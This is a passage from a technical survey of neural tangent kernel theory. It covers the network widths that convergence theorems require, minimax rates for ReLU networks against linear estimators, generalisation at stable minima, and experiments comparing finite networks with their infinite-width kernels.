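The first three parts shrink as the width m grows, and together they are at most of order L^(14/3)T⁴/m^(1/3) after T steps. For a target in the kernel's space, with no assumption about eigenvalue decay, the best T is √n and the fourth part is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The first three parts are this small only if m is at least of order L¹⁴n^7.5.

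For 1,000 data points and two hidden layers, the width bound is about 5 × 10²⁶ units per layer, ignoring an unspecified constant. This still improves on an earlier regression theorem for deep ReLU networks, which needed a width exponential in the depth L. Stochastic gradient descent achieves the same rate with about n single-example gradients instead of n^1.5, but the width bound then grows like L²⁰.

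The proof uses depth less than the result suggests. Zhou and colleagues use a mirrored initialisation in the last hidden layer, which also cancels the gradients of all earlier layers. So at the start of training, only the last hidden layer contributes to the kernel, and the layers below it act as fixed random features.

Yang and Li prove that fewer units are enough for a network with one hidden layer when only the hidden weights are trained. If the kernel's eigenvalues decay as i^(−2α), a width of order n^(25α/(2α + 1))d^(5/2) is enough. With ten inputs and the NTK's usual eigenvalue decay, the exponent of n is about 6.5, which means about 10²² units for 1,000 points. They compare this with two earlier theorems for deep networks, which require widths of order n²⁴ or more, and so at least 10⁷² units for the same data. Because the shallow network reaches the same rate, these results give no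 statistical reason to prefer a deep one.

*Generalization Ability of Wide Residual Networks* (Lai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding results for deep networks with skip connections and inputs on a sphere, including that overfitted networks predict poorly. Its bound on the distance between the network's kernel and the limiting kernel shrinks with the width m like m^(−1/12), up to a logarithmic factor, so halving the bound takes a network about 4,000 times as wide.

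| Result | Noise | Target f* | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, early stopping, one input | Gaussian | in the NTK's space | large enough, no figure |
| Lai and colleagues, interpolation, evenly spaced inputs | Gaussian | in the NTK's space | large enough, no figure |
| Haas and colleagues, overfitting fails | Gaussian | smooth, zero near the boundary, not zero everywhere | kernel theorem |
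| Haas and colleagues, spiky kernels | finite mean square of outputs | any | kernel theorem |
| Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, training to convergence | none | Lipschitz | about n⁴ |
| El Khoury and colleagues, early stopping, two or more inputs | bounded outputs | Sobolev order above ½ | polynomial in n |
| Yang and Li, early stopping | sub-Gaussian (tails no heavier than a Gaussian's) | in the NTK's space | n^(25α/(2α + 1))d^(5/2) |
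| Zhou and colleagues, early stopping, L hidden layers | outputs between −1 and 1 | in the kernel's space (β = ½) | L¹⁴n^7.5 |

All these widths are sufficient, but none of the papers proves that they are necessary. The exponents come mostly from worst-case bounds on how far the kernel can drift during training. The networks in the papers' experiments have between 1,000 and 20,000 hidden units.

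## Functions of uneven smoothness: where fixed kernels fall short

A few sharp kinks can make a Sobolev norm infinite even if the function is straight everywhere else. Many real regression functions look like this. The response to a drug, for example, may be flat up to some dose and then rise steeply. As the amount of data grows, the error of kernel methods on such functions falls more slowly than that of the best methods, and the difference in rates grows with the number of input variables.

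### One smoothing rule for the whole curve

Smoothing splines, kernel ridge regression and kernel-regime training with a preset stopping time are all linear estimators. They predict

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x)yᵢ,

where the weights aᵢ(x) do not depend on the outputs. For a smoothing spline with n evenly spaced inputs on [0, 1], the weights have the same shape at every x away from the ends. They spread over a distance h of order (λ/n)^(1/4), so the spline averages as many neighbours at a kink as it does on a flat stretch.

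Suppose f* is straight except for one kink, where its slope changes by 1. On the straight parts a large h is best, because averaging about nh points leaves a variance of about σ²/(nh). At the kink, averaging rounds off the corner, causing an error of about h over a length of about h, which adds about h³ to the excess risk. With σ = 1, the total h³ + 1/(nh) is smallest when h is of order n^(−1/4), which gives a total of order n^(−3/4).

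The estimator would do better with a small h at the kink and a large h elsewhere. A kernel can be built to smooth less in one region, but someone has to choose the region before seeing the outputs. Choosing λ by cross-validation makes the weights depend on the outputs, but it still gives a single λ for the whole curve.

In *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, Parhi and Nowak illustrate the problem with noisy data from a piecewise linear function that oscillates much faster in some places than in others. A cubic smoothing spline with a large λ flattens the fast oscillations, and one with a small λ fits the noise where the function oscillates slowly. A fit that penalises ∫ |f″| dx follows the function in both regions. They adjusted λ by hand, so the comparison is only qualitative.

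### The gap with one input

The difference between movable and fixed kinks explains the two rates for functions on an interval with ∫ |f″| dx ≤ 1. A piecewise linear function with K freely placed kinks can approximate any function in this class to within about 1/K². The squared error is then about 1/K⁴, and estimating the segments from n noisy observations adds about K/n. The sum is smallest when K is of order n^(1/5), which gives an excess risk of order n^(−4/5).

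If the K kinks must be evenly spaced, a sharp bend of f* may fall between two of them. The error there is about 1/K over a length of about 1/K, so the integrated squared error is about 1/K³. Balancing this against the variance of about K/n gives a rate of n^(−3/4), the same as for the smoothing spline.

Donoho and Johnstone proved in 1998 that the minimax rate for this class is n^(−4/5) and that the best rate for any linear estimator is n^(−3/4). The cubic smoothing spline attains n^(−3/4) up to logarithmic factors. The locally adaptive splines of Mammen and van de Geer attain n^(−4/5), as does wavelet shrinkage, which sets small wavelet coefficients of the data to zero. With one input, a ReLU network trained to a global minimum with weight decay also attains n^(−4/5), so it does not improve on these methods from the 1990s.

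The gap is also small. Ignoring constants, the two rates differ by a factor of n^(1/20), which is 1.4 for a thousand data points and 2 for a million.

### The gap with several inputs

For d inputs, the corresponding class contains the functions on the unit ball whose total-variation cost (the total absolute mass over hyperplanes) is at most a constant. Parhi and Nowak prove that the minimax rate is n^(−(d + 3)/(2d + 3)), and that the global minimiser of the regression problem with this cost attains it up to logarithmic factors. No linear estimator can achieve a rate better than n^(−3/(d + 3)) over the same class for large enough n.

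The first exponent follows from how well K units can approximate functions in the class. The worst-case approximation error is of order K^(−(d + 3)/(2d)), and balancing its square against K/n gives the rate.

The linear exponent comes from counting ripples. If its slope changes by about 1, a ripple of width h running along a hyperplane has height about h. It occupies a strip of width h, so its mean square is about h³. One can choose about h^(−d) ripples of this width, with different directions and positions, that are nearly orthogonal to one another.

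Suppose f* contains only one of these ripples. A linear estimator must fix in advance how much of each ripple's component to keep. If it keeps them all, the noise adds about h^(−d)/n to the error. If it drops one, it risks an error of h³. The two are equal when h = n^(−1/(d + 3)), which gives an error of n^(−3/(d + 3)). A nonlinear estimator can instead measure all the components and keep only those that stand out from the noise, which avoids most of the variance.

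| Inputs d | Best exponent | Best linear exponent | Extra data to halve the error, best method | Extra data to halve the error, best linear method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 2.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 3.4 times | 20 times |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 3.9 times | 20 billion times |

The table leaves out constants that depend on d, so it describes how the error shrinks but not its size at a given n.

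The linear exponent, 3/(d + 3), is the one for a Sobolev class of order 3/2. Every function in the variation space lies in H^s for all s below 3/2, so the early-stopping theorem of El Khoury and colleagues implies that, with two or more inputs, a wide network in the kernel regime can achieve exponents arbitrarily close to 3/(d + 3). The lower bound is therefore nearly sharp, and ordinary kernels nearly attain it.

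A kernel can also reach the faster exponent, but only on a smaller class. The random-feature kernel achieves the rate n^(−(d + 3)/(2d + 3)) on its Sobolev space of order (d + 3)/2, which contains no individual ReLU unit. The variation space has the same minimax rate, although it contains this Sobolev space and also functions that vary sharply in a few directions.

Parhi and Nowak compare a ReLU network with weight decay to a thin-plate spline on two functions of two inputs. Both recover a sum of three Gaussian bumps well. On a triangle wave that runs in one random direction, the network does well but the spline does poorly, even with λ adjusted by hand for the best result.

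According to *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks* (2023), least-squares fits with shallow ReLU networks also reach the optimal rate n^(−2α/(d + 2α)) for ordinary smooth functions, meaning those with α bounded derivatives (in the Hölder sense, which allows fractional α), as long as α is below (d + 3)/2.

### The gap between a minimiser and a training run

The faster rate applies to a global minimiser of the non-convex weight-decay objective, with λ suited to f*. Parhi and Nowak assume that training reaches such a minimiser, and they mention greedy algorithms, which build the function step by step, as an alternative to gradient descent.

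Vardi and Shamir showed in 2021, using three data points in three dimensions, that predicting where gradient descent ends is hard in the worst case even for a single ReLU unit, and even if training reaches a global minimum. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) describes the endpoint exactly for networks of one or two units, under certain conditions and for data of sufficiently high dimension.

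Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) write in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* that it is largely unknown when training algorithms for wide networks converge to the minimisers studied in the variational theory. They prove a partial result for stochastic gradient descent with weight decay on all parameters, including biases, and Gaussian noise added at every step. The result holds in a limit where first the width grows and the step size shrinks, then the training time grows, and finally the added noise vanishes. In this limit the hidden weights and biases line up along finitely many directions, so the learned function has finitely many linear pieces.

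The number of directions is at most 2P − 1, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can split the training inputs into two groups. For one-dimensional inputs, P grows in proportion to n. For 1,000 ten-dimensional inputs in general position, P is greater than 10²³, so the theorem guarantees a finite number of directions but not a small one.

### What a fixed step size rules out

Without weight decay, the training objective does not limit the total variation of the slope, but the step size still can. Near a minimum the training loss is roughly quadratic, with curvature given by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the parameters. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue κ, each gradient step of size η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηκ. If κ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1 and each step overshoots by more than the last.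 Gradient descent can therefore settle only at minima where the largest eigenvalue is at most 2/η. Cohen and colleagues observed in 2020 that this eigenvalue typically rises during training until it hovers around 2/η, a state they called the edge of stability.

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, turn this limit into a bound on the learned function. They extend a theorem by Mulayoff and colleagues that covered only networks that fit the data exactly. Take one input, one hidden ReLU layer and a training loss equal to half the mean squared residual. At any point where the loss is twice differentiable and the largest eigenvalue is at most 2/η,

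∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + Mr.

Here r is the root-mean-square residual on the training data, M is the largest |xᵢ| (or 1, if that is greater), and the weight g(x) ≥ 0 depends only on the training inputs.

The absolute value appears for the same reason as in weight decay. The Hessian is the average of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ over the data plus a term that contains the residuals, which accounts for Mr. The largest eigenvalue of the first part is at least the squared length of the average gradient. For a unit with its kink at u that is active to the right, the derivative with respect to the output weight v averages |w|A, where A is the mean of (x − u)₊ over the data. The average derivatives with respect to w and b together have length |v|B, where B depends only on which data points lie to the right of u. The output bias has derivative 1, so the squared length is

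1 + Σⱼ (wⱼ²Aⱼ² + vⱼ²Bⱼ²) ≥ 1 + 2 Σⱼ |vⱼ||wⱼ|AⱼBⱼ.

The weight g(u) is the smaller of the product AB and the corresponding product for units active to the left. Weight decay penalises the size |v||w| of every kink equally, whereas the step size bounds the sum of these sizes weighted by g.

The weight g falls quickly towards the edges of the data. For inputs spread uniformly over [−1, 1], g is 0.14 at x = 0, 0.02 at x = 0.5 and 0.00017 at x = 0.9. According to this bound, a kink near the edge can be hundreds of times as large as one in the middle without making the minimum any sharper.

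In the running example, with the inputs centred at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the integral ∫ |f″|g dx is 0.71 for the tent and 0.23 for the straight-line joins, if we place the joins' kinks just outside the two inner points. The step-size bound therefore favours the joins, whereas weight decay that penalises the biases favours the tent. We can also replace the right-hand part of the joins with a line that stays at height 1 until x = 1.4 and then drops to 0 at x = 1.5. The slope then changes by 10 instead of 1, but g is ten times smaller at the new kink, so the integral is still 0.23. This cliff raises ∫ |f″| dx from 2 to 11, so weight decay would rule it out.

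Inside the range of the data, the bound prevents the network from fitting noise exactly. If the outputs are pure noise at n evenly spaced inputs, the slope of an interpolating function changes by about σn at the majority of them. Qiao and colleagues prove that the weighted integral is then at least of order σn², so gradient descent can settle at an interpolating function only if η is at most of order 1/(σn²). For n = 1,000 and σ = 1, this limit is about one millionth, up to a constant.

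This is consistent with the kernel regime, where networks interpolate the data. In the standard parametrisation, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grows in proportion to the width m, as the kernel does, which is why Jin and Montúfar's learning rate shrinks like 1/m. With a fixed learning rate, a wide enough network cannot settle at their solution.

Qiao and colleagues also bound the error on any interval where g stays above a positive constant. For uniformly distributed inputs and large n, the middle two-thirds of the range is such an interval. If f* has bounded ∫ |f″| dx and the network's parameters are bounded, the mean squared error at the data points in the interval is at most of order n^(−4/5), up to logarithms. No linear estimator can match this rate. The theorem assumes that the network's training error on the interval is no larger than that of f*. In the experiments, gradient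 descent met this condition for a wide range of step sizes, but there is no proof that it always does.

The step size η plays the role of λ. A larger η permits less total variation and so smooths more, until the permitted functions are too smooth to approximate f* well. In the experiments, the error first fell and then rose as η increased.

The result depends on the squared loss. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, study classification with the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yf(x))), which flattens out as predictions become confident. For any labels at n evenly spaced inputs, they construct a network whose prediction has the correct sign and size γ at every point, and where the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian is at most of order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). With n = 1,000 and γ = 20, this is about 0.04, ignoring the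 constant. The network has memorised every noisy label, yet the loss around it is very flat. Near-optimal error bounds hold only in the region where predictions remain uncertain, and under further assumptions.

### Several inputs: points that one unit can isolate

For d inputs the same argument bounds Σⱼ |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖g, where g now depends on each unit's hyperplane. Consider a unit that is active at only one training point xᵢ and adds a height c there. Its contribution to the bounded sum is

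|c|√(1 + ‖xᵢ‖²)/n²,

however steep the unit is. For n = 1,000 this is about a millionth of c. With one input, only the leftmost and rightmost points can be isolated like this, which is how the cliff arose. With many inputs, a hyperplane can cut off a large share of the points one at a time.

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, work out how this affects the error when the inputs are uniform on the unit ball. The weight g for a hyperplane at distance t from the centre behaves like (1 − t)^(d + 2), so with ten-dimensional inputs it is about 4,000 times smaller at t = ½ than at the centre. They prove that, for d > 1, no estimator has a worst-case error below order n^(−2/(d + 1)) over the functions with a bounded weighted cost.

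The exponent comes from counting caps, the pieces that hyperplanes cut off the ball. About n^((d − 1)/(d + 1)) disjoint caps can each hold roughly one data point. Together these caps hold a fraction n^(−2/(d + 1)) of the data, and a function in the class can take an arbitrary value in each cap. With 1,000 points and ten inputs, this fraction is about 0.28, ignoring constants.

For stable minima that fit the data at least as well as f* does, Liang and colleagues prove an upper bound of order n^(−(d + 3)/(2d² + 6d + 3)), up to logarithms. With ten inputs, the exponent is 0.05 in the upper bound and 0.18 in the lower bound, so the true rate for the class is uncertain. Both are far below the 0.57 that weight decay achieves at a global minimum, but that figure is for a different class, since the functions with a bounded weighted cost include many that weight decay would exclude. Even with one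 input, the rate over the whole range of the data can be no better than n^(−1/2), because of the edges.

Their experiments suggest that gradient descent does use this loophole. They trained a network of 2,048 units on 512 noisy samples of a linear function of ten inputs, with noise variance 1. With η = 0.9 and no weight decay, each unit ended up active on at most 10% of the data but kept large weights, and the mean squared error was 1.1, close to the noise variance. With weight decay and η = 0.01, the error was 0.055. The two runs differ in step size as well as weight decay, and a linear target is an easy case for weight decay, so the gap may not be as large on other problems.

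### How the geometry of the inputs changes the result

How easily a unit can isolate a data point depends on where the inputs lie. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) study rotationally symmetric inputs in the d-dimensional unit ball, where the probability of lying within ε of the unit sphere is about ε^α. The uniform distribution on the ball has α = 1. Their lower bound on the worst-case gap between training and test error is of order n^(−2α/(d − 1 + 2α)). In ten dimensions, this is n^(−0.53) for α = 5, which places most points well inside the ball, and n^(−0.02) for α = 0.1.

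If all the inputs lie exactly on the sphere, a hyperplane can separate each one from the rest. A network with at most n units can then fit any outputs between −D and D, with a largest eigenvalue of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. For n = 1,000 and D = 1 this is 1.003, so even a step size of 1.99 does not rule out memorising pure noise. The construction needs hidden biases. Without them, every unit's hyperplane passes through the centre, so the unit is active on about half of the sphere. The generalisation gap for uniformly distributed inputs then shrinks roughly like n^(−1/4).

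Low-dimensional structure in the data has the opposite effect. On a line in a high-dimensional space, each unit has at most one kink, as it would with one-dimensional input. If the data come from a mixture of J uniform distributions on k-dimensional balls, the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2k + 4)), up to logarithms, for any input dimension d. The bound also contains a factor J^(4/k), which is 160,000 for 20 lines, so it is informative only for astronomically large n. The practical support comes from experiments. In 50 dimensions with noise variance 1, the error was 1.02 for points on a sphere and 0.07 for points on 20 lines.

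Real images fall somewhere in between. Liang and colleagues used the same target function to label 30,000 MNIST digits and 30,000 random Gaussian inputs. Gradient descent soon interpolated the Gaussian data but did not overfit the digits for tens of thousands of steps.

The architecture can change the geometry too. In a convolutional network, each hidden unit sees only small patches of the input, such as a few neighbouring pixels, and applies the same weights to every patch. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (Liang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the weight g then depends on the patches pooled from all training inputs, not on the full inputs. If the inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions and each patch has p coordinates, a typical patch has length only about √(p/d) times the radius. Most patches therefore lie close together near the centre, where a single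 hyperplane cannot easily separate one from the rest.

For a fixed patch size, the generalisation gap is at most of order n^(−1/6 + O(p/d)), on the same kind of data that a fully connected network can memorise at a flat minimum. This rate is slow: halving the bound takes at least 64 times as much data. The bound also depends on the patches being hard to isolate. Liang and colleagues construct data sets where a hyperplane can separate individual patches from all the others, and on these a convolutional network can also interpolate at a flat minimum. They find that patches of the usual sizes in CIFAR-10 photographs are highly concentrated and hard to isolate.

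## How closely finite networks follow the limit

The theorems that relate a trained network to a fixed kernel require very large widths, in some cases more than 10²² units for 1,000 data points. Real networks usually have hundreds or thousands of units per layer, so we need experiments to test whether they behave as their kernels predict. Whether the kernels generalise as well as good networks do is a separate question, because a network may match its kernel on a task where both do badly.

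### Trained networks against their kernels

The kernels do well on small tabular data sets. Geifman and colleagues compared classifiers on 90 data sets from the UCI repository, each with fewer than 5,000 points. The NTK averaged 81.95% accuracy and trained fully connected networks averaged 81.02%, both figures taken from an earlier study by Arora and colleagues. A Laplace kernel, modified to grow with the length of the inputs as the NTK does, averaged 81.74%.

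The same comparison on two very large physics data sets gave mixed results. On 11 million simulated particle collisions, the NTK had an AUC of 82.1%, compared with 81.6% for a shallow network and 88.5% for a deep one. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On the other data set, with 5 million points, the deep network led the NTK by only 0.2 points.

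Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), using 45,000 training photographs from CIFAR-10. They trained each network with squared loss and a small learning rate, to stay close to the conditions of the theory, and solved the kernel regression exactly. The fully connected network had three layers of 2,048 units. The convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels and either flattened the final grid of features into a list or averaged it over all positions (pooling).

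| Architecture | One network (%) | Average of 64 networks (%) | Infinite NTK (%) | Infinite random-feature kernel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2 | 58 | 58.3 | 58.6 |
| Convolutional, flattened | 60.7 | 71 | 66.8 | 66.7 |
| Convolutional, pooled | 80.6 | 85 | 77.0 | 78.0 |

The networks in the table use the NTK parametrisation. A single fully connected network's accuracy is 12 points below its kernel's, but averaging the outputs of 64 networks with different random starts closes the gap. So most of the shortfall comes from the random starting function, which the theory predicts will survive training between the data points. Subtracting that function from a single network raises its accuracy to 51.7%. A single pooled convolutional network is already more accurate than its kernel, and averaging widens the difference.

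In a convolutional network that flattens its features instead of pooling them, sharing weights between image positions has no effect on the infinite-width kernel. Lee and colleagues found that wide flattened networks were no more robust to shifted images than fully connected ones, whereas a narrower network with weight decay was more robust.

Common training practices also make finite networks depart from the limit. Above a critical learning rate, a wide network no longer trains like its linearisation. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas ridge regression with the NTK pulls them towards their starting values. With weight decay and early stopping, the flattened network's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 75.9%, well above that of its kernel.

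### Three predictions at practical widths

Two models can have similar accuracy and still compute different functions. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, show a regression example where a three-layer network of width 128 and its infinite-width limit make very different predictions. Making the network ten times wider did not bring the predictions much closer. The paper then tests three practical predictions of the kernel theory.

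In the infinite-width limit, natural gradient descent should fit every component of the data at a similar speed, because it corrects each step for the kernel's eigenvalues. A theorem by Zhang and colleagues guarantees fast convergence if the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is positive and the gradients change little near the starting weights. The theorem's measure of that change must be at most ½. Wenger and colleagues computed this measure for a network with one hidden layer, a case the theorem covers, on 16 data points with two inputs each. It stayed above ½ even with 10 million units. For a convolutional network on 400 CIFAR-10 images, it was many orders of magnitude too large.

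The test shows that the kernel argument cannot explain fast convergence in these networks. Natural gradient descent may still converge quickly, because these conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

The next prediction concerns uncertainty in contextual bandit problems, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and observes only that action's reward. A common rule picks the action with the highest predicted reward plus γ times the uncertainty of the prediction. Kernel theory gives a formula for γ, but for a three-layer network the value soon became so large that the algorithm did little except explore. The results were often no better than random choice, and were the same at widths of 100 and 1,024. A constant γ of 0.01 worked best, but that value would not be known in advance. Calibrating the uncertainty by a standard Bayesian method did nearly as well. Because that method still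 uses the tangent kernel of the finite trained network, the failure lies in the infinite-width formula for γ.

Kernel theory also suggests that wide networks should forget less when they learn several tasks in sequence, since their weights barely move. This held for a network with one hidden layer on rotated digits. For deep convolutional networks, forgetting fell with width only when training was short, and mainly because the networks had learned less to begin with. When Wenger and colleagues trained them fully on each task, forgetting did not fall with width, and the weights moved far from their starting values.

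### Learning curves

Accuracy at one data size can favour the network or the kernel by chance. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore measured how fast the error falls as data are added, on the task of telling dogs from horses in a large set of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. They used the NTK parametrisation and the same optimiser settings throughout, so that the network and its kernels would agree exactly at infinite width. In each case the error fell roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples.

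| Model | Exponent β | Extra data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained convolutional network | 0.307 | 9.6 times |
| Infinite NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Tangent kernel of the finite network before training | 0.185 | 42 times |

The network's advantage persisted when Vyas and colleagues changed the width, learning rate, batch size or stopping rule, and the network's exponent stayed between 0.26 and 0.33. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021), Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had earlier compared finite networks with their own kernels at the start of training. According to Vyas and colleagues, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also found that the network's error falls faster than the kernel's.

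Because the network must agree with its kernel at infinite width, a network that beats its kernel must eventually get worse as it widens. Vyas and colleagues observed this with 4,000 training images, where accuracy first improved with width and then declined towards that of the infinite NTK. The decline was clearer when the task was to decide whether a photographed digit is odd or even, where they could reach a width of 4,096 channels with 1,000 images. Lee and colleagues mostly saw accuracy rise with width. This is expected for fully connected networks, because their kernels outperform them.

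The difference seems to come from changes in the kernel during training. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on between 1,000 and about a million images, computed each trained network's tangent kernel, and used it to fit 500 images. Kernels from networks trained on more images did better on the 500. The kernel also kept improving through most of training, whereas earlier work had suggested that it settles after a few epochs. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, makes the related point that infinite Bayesian networks cannot learn a representation from the data, because their kernel depends only on settings chosen beforehand.

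These measurements all date from 2023 or earlier and used small images or tabular data, so they do not show how far today's much larger networks are from the kernel limit. In a 2026 review, Lavie and colleagues still describe practical networks as often far from it.

### One hidden unit in many dimensions

A counting argument shows why a fixed kernel can need so much more data. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in ℝ¹⁰⁰ and the target is a single unit (w·x)₊, where w is an unknown direction. About 200 noise-free examples determine w, because roughly half the outputs are positive and each positive output gives a linear equation in the 100 coordinates of w.

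Kernel regression instead approximates the target by a weighted sum of the n functions k(·, xᵢ). These functions depend on the inputs but not on the outputs, so they span an n-dimensional space that doesn't depend on w. The degree-4 part of the target's spherical harmonic expansion lies in a space with about 4.4 million dimensions and can point in many directions within it, depending on w. On average over w, a fixed n-dimensional space therefore captures at most a fraction n/4,400,000 of that part, which is about 2% for n = 100,000. The bound is even smaller for higher degrees.

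For the ReLU, the parts of degree 4 and above make up only about 3% of the target's variance, so a kernel can still do fairly well by learning a quadratic function. It would learn almost nothing of a target made up only of the degree-4 part. The argument holds for every kernel and every choice of λ.

Yehudai and Shamir prove in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) that, with Gaussian inputs, random features cannot learn a suitably chosen ReLU unit to within a fixed small error unless the number of features or the size of the output weights is exponential in the input dimension d.

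Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, trained 50-unit networks on a similar problem, using 1,000 examples with 100-dimensional inputs and outputs generated by three ReLU units. Networks with small starting weights predicted well. As the starting weights grew, the test error rose and then levelled off at that of the linearised model, even when they stopped training at the point of lowest test error.

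### Why the starting scale matters

Chizat and colleagues call it lazy training when a network fits the data before its gradients change much. They give a simple test,

κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²,

where Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters at the start. Training is lazy if κ is much smaller than 1. If f₀ = 0, multiplying the output by 10 makes κ ten times smaller, so almost any model can be made lazy, wide or not.

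The factor in front of the sum over hidden units therefore matters. We can see its effect exactly in a toy network with one data point, (1, 1), and no activation function:

f(x) = α Σⱼ sⱼvⱼwⱼx.

Half of the m signs sⱼ are +1 and half are −1, and all the weights start at 1, so f₀ = 0. During training, the weights of the positive units grow by a factor of e^τ and those of the negative units shrink by the same factor. The output at x = 1 is αm·sinh(2τ), and training ends when it equals 1. By that time, the tangent kernel has grown by a factor of √(1 + 1/(αm)²).

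| Factor α | Width m | Change in each weight | Growth of the tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√m | 100 | about 5% | 0.5% |
| 1/√m | 10,000 | about 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 1/m | any | +55% or −36% | 41% |

With the factor 1/√m, the network becomes lazier as it widens, meaning that each weight moves less during training. With 1/m, the weights move by the same amount at every width, and the limit is not a kernel method. In this limit, called the mean-field limit, an equation describes how the distribution of hidden units evolves. The tangent kernel starts m times smaller than with 1/√m, so the learning rate must be m times larger to train in the same time. Starting all weights at 10 instead of 1 makes the 1/m network lazy again, with each weight changing by about 0.5%.

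Yang and Hu extended this analysis to deep networks in 2021. In a broad family of parametrisations, every stable, non-trivial infinite-width limit either learns features or trains as a fixed kernel, but not both.

Chizat and colleagues also made standard image networks lazy by multiplying their outputs by 10⁷. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for a widened VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for a widened ResNet. The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on their training data, so they had not finished fitting it. Lee and colleagues had the same problem with a linearised pooled network, which was still below 90% training accuracy after more than 10 million steps. When they solved the infinite-width kernel regression exactly, test accuracy was 77.0%. Slow optimisation therefore probably explains much of the roughly 30-point gap, but not all of it.

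### From a smooth spline to a few kinks

With one input, a unit's kink moves freely only if its output weight is large compared with its hidden weight and bias, as we saw earlier. Williams and colleagues work out how freely it moves from the gradient flow of a single unit v(wx + b)₊. Write p = (w, b) and q = vp. The length of q determines how sharply the unit bends the curve, and its direction determines where the kink is. If G is the gradient of the training error with respect to q, then v changes at the rate −p·G and p at the rate −vG, so

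dq/dt = −v²G − (p·G)p.

The response of q to the gradient has strength v² + w² + b² along q but only v² perpendicular to q, the direction that moves the kink. For w = b = 1, the perpendicular response is 0.5% as strong as the response along q when v = 0.1, and 98% as strong when v = 10.

A kink that can move often ends up at a data point. Its drift depends on the residuals at the data points where the unit is active, and when the kink crosses a data point, the unit switches on or off there. If that point's residual is large enough compared with the others, the drift can point towards it from both sides, and kinks collect there.

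In one experiment, Williams and colleagues fitted samples of a sine wave while increasing the output weights relative to the hidden weights. The fitted curve, smooth at first, developed clusters of kinks at the samples. Each cluster acts much like a single kink, so the curve needs only about as many effective kinks as there are data points.

Adding a penalty on the total size of the units connects the mean-field regime to weight decay. Williams and colleagues note that, under suitable starting conditions, the mean-field flow then reaches a global minimiser of the training error plus a multiple of ∫ |f″| dx. With one input, they see no clear advantage for either regime, but they expect the difference to matter in high dimensions, where kernels do worse.

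### The case for the kernel limit

Researchers on the kernel limit accept many of these criticisms. Holzmüller and Schölpple cite the papers by Yehudai, Ortiz-Jiménez, Vyas, Wenger and their co-authors as evidence of what the kernel regime cannot model. They defend the regime as "one of the models most amenable to theoretical analysis", and use it, for instance, to work out how the choice of activation function affects the smoothness of the learned function. No comparably explicit formula exists for deep networks whose features change during training.

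Lee and colleagues found that the average of many wide fully connected networks, trained with a small learning rate, has almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the corresponding kernel. They also found that early stopping and ridge regularisation have nearly the same effect on kernel predictions, as the theory suggests. These results support the kernel as a model of fully connected networks trained with a small learning rate, but not of pooled convolutional networks.

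Third, the kernel serves as a baseline for measuring how much a network gains from learning features. It has the same architecture as the network but fixed features, so the difference between them reflects feature learning along with any other effects of finite width. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, treat the NTK similarly, as one solvable limit beside mean-field theories that track how the features change. They name the effects of finite width and finite data as the main frontier.

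An explicit formula can still take a lot of computation to evaluate. Lee and colleagues needed about 1,200 GPU hours to compute one pooled convolutional kernel for CIFAR-10. Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, estimate that the full tangent kernel of a ResNet-50 network on the 1.3 million ImageNet images has 1.69 × 10¹² entries, or about 13.5 terabytes in double precision. They reduce the computation by a factor of up to 100,000 by replacing the data with a small synthetic set and compressing the gradients. Their kernel comes from a trained network, so it reflects features learned from the data, which the infinite-width kernel cannot do. Other researchers have used kernels from trained networks to detect shifts in the data and to estimate uncertainty.
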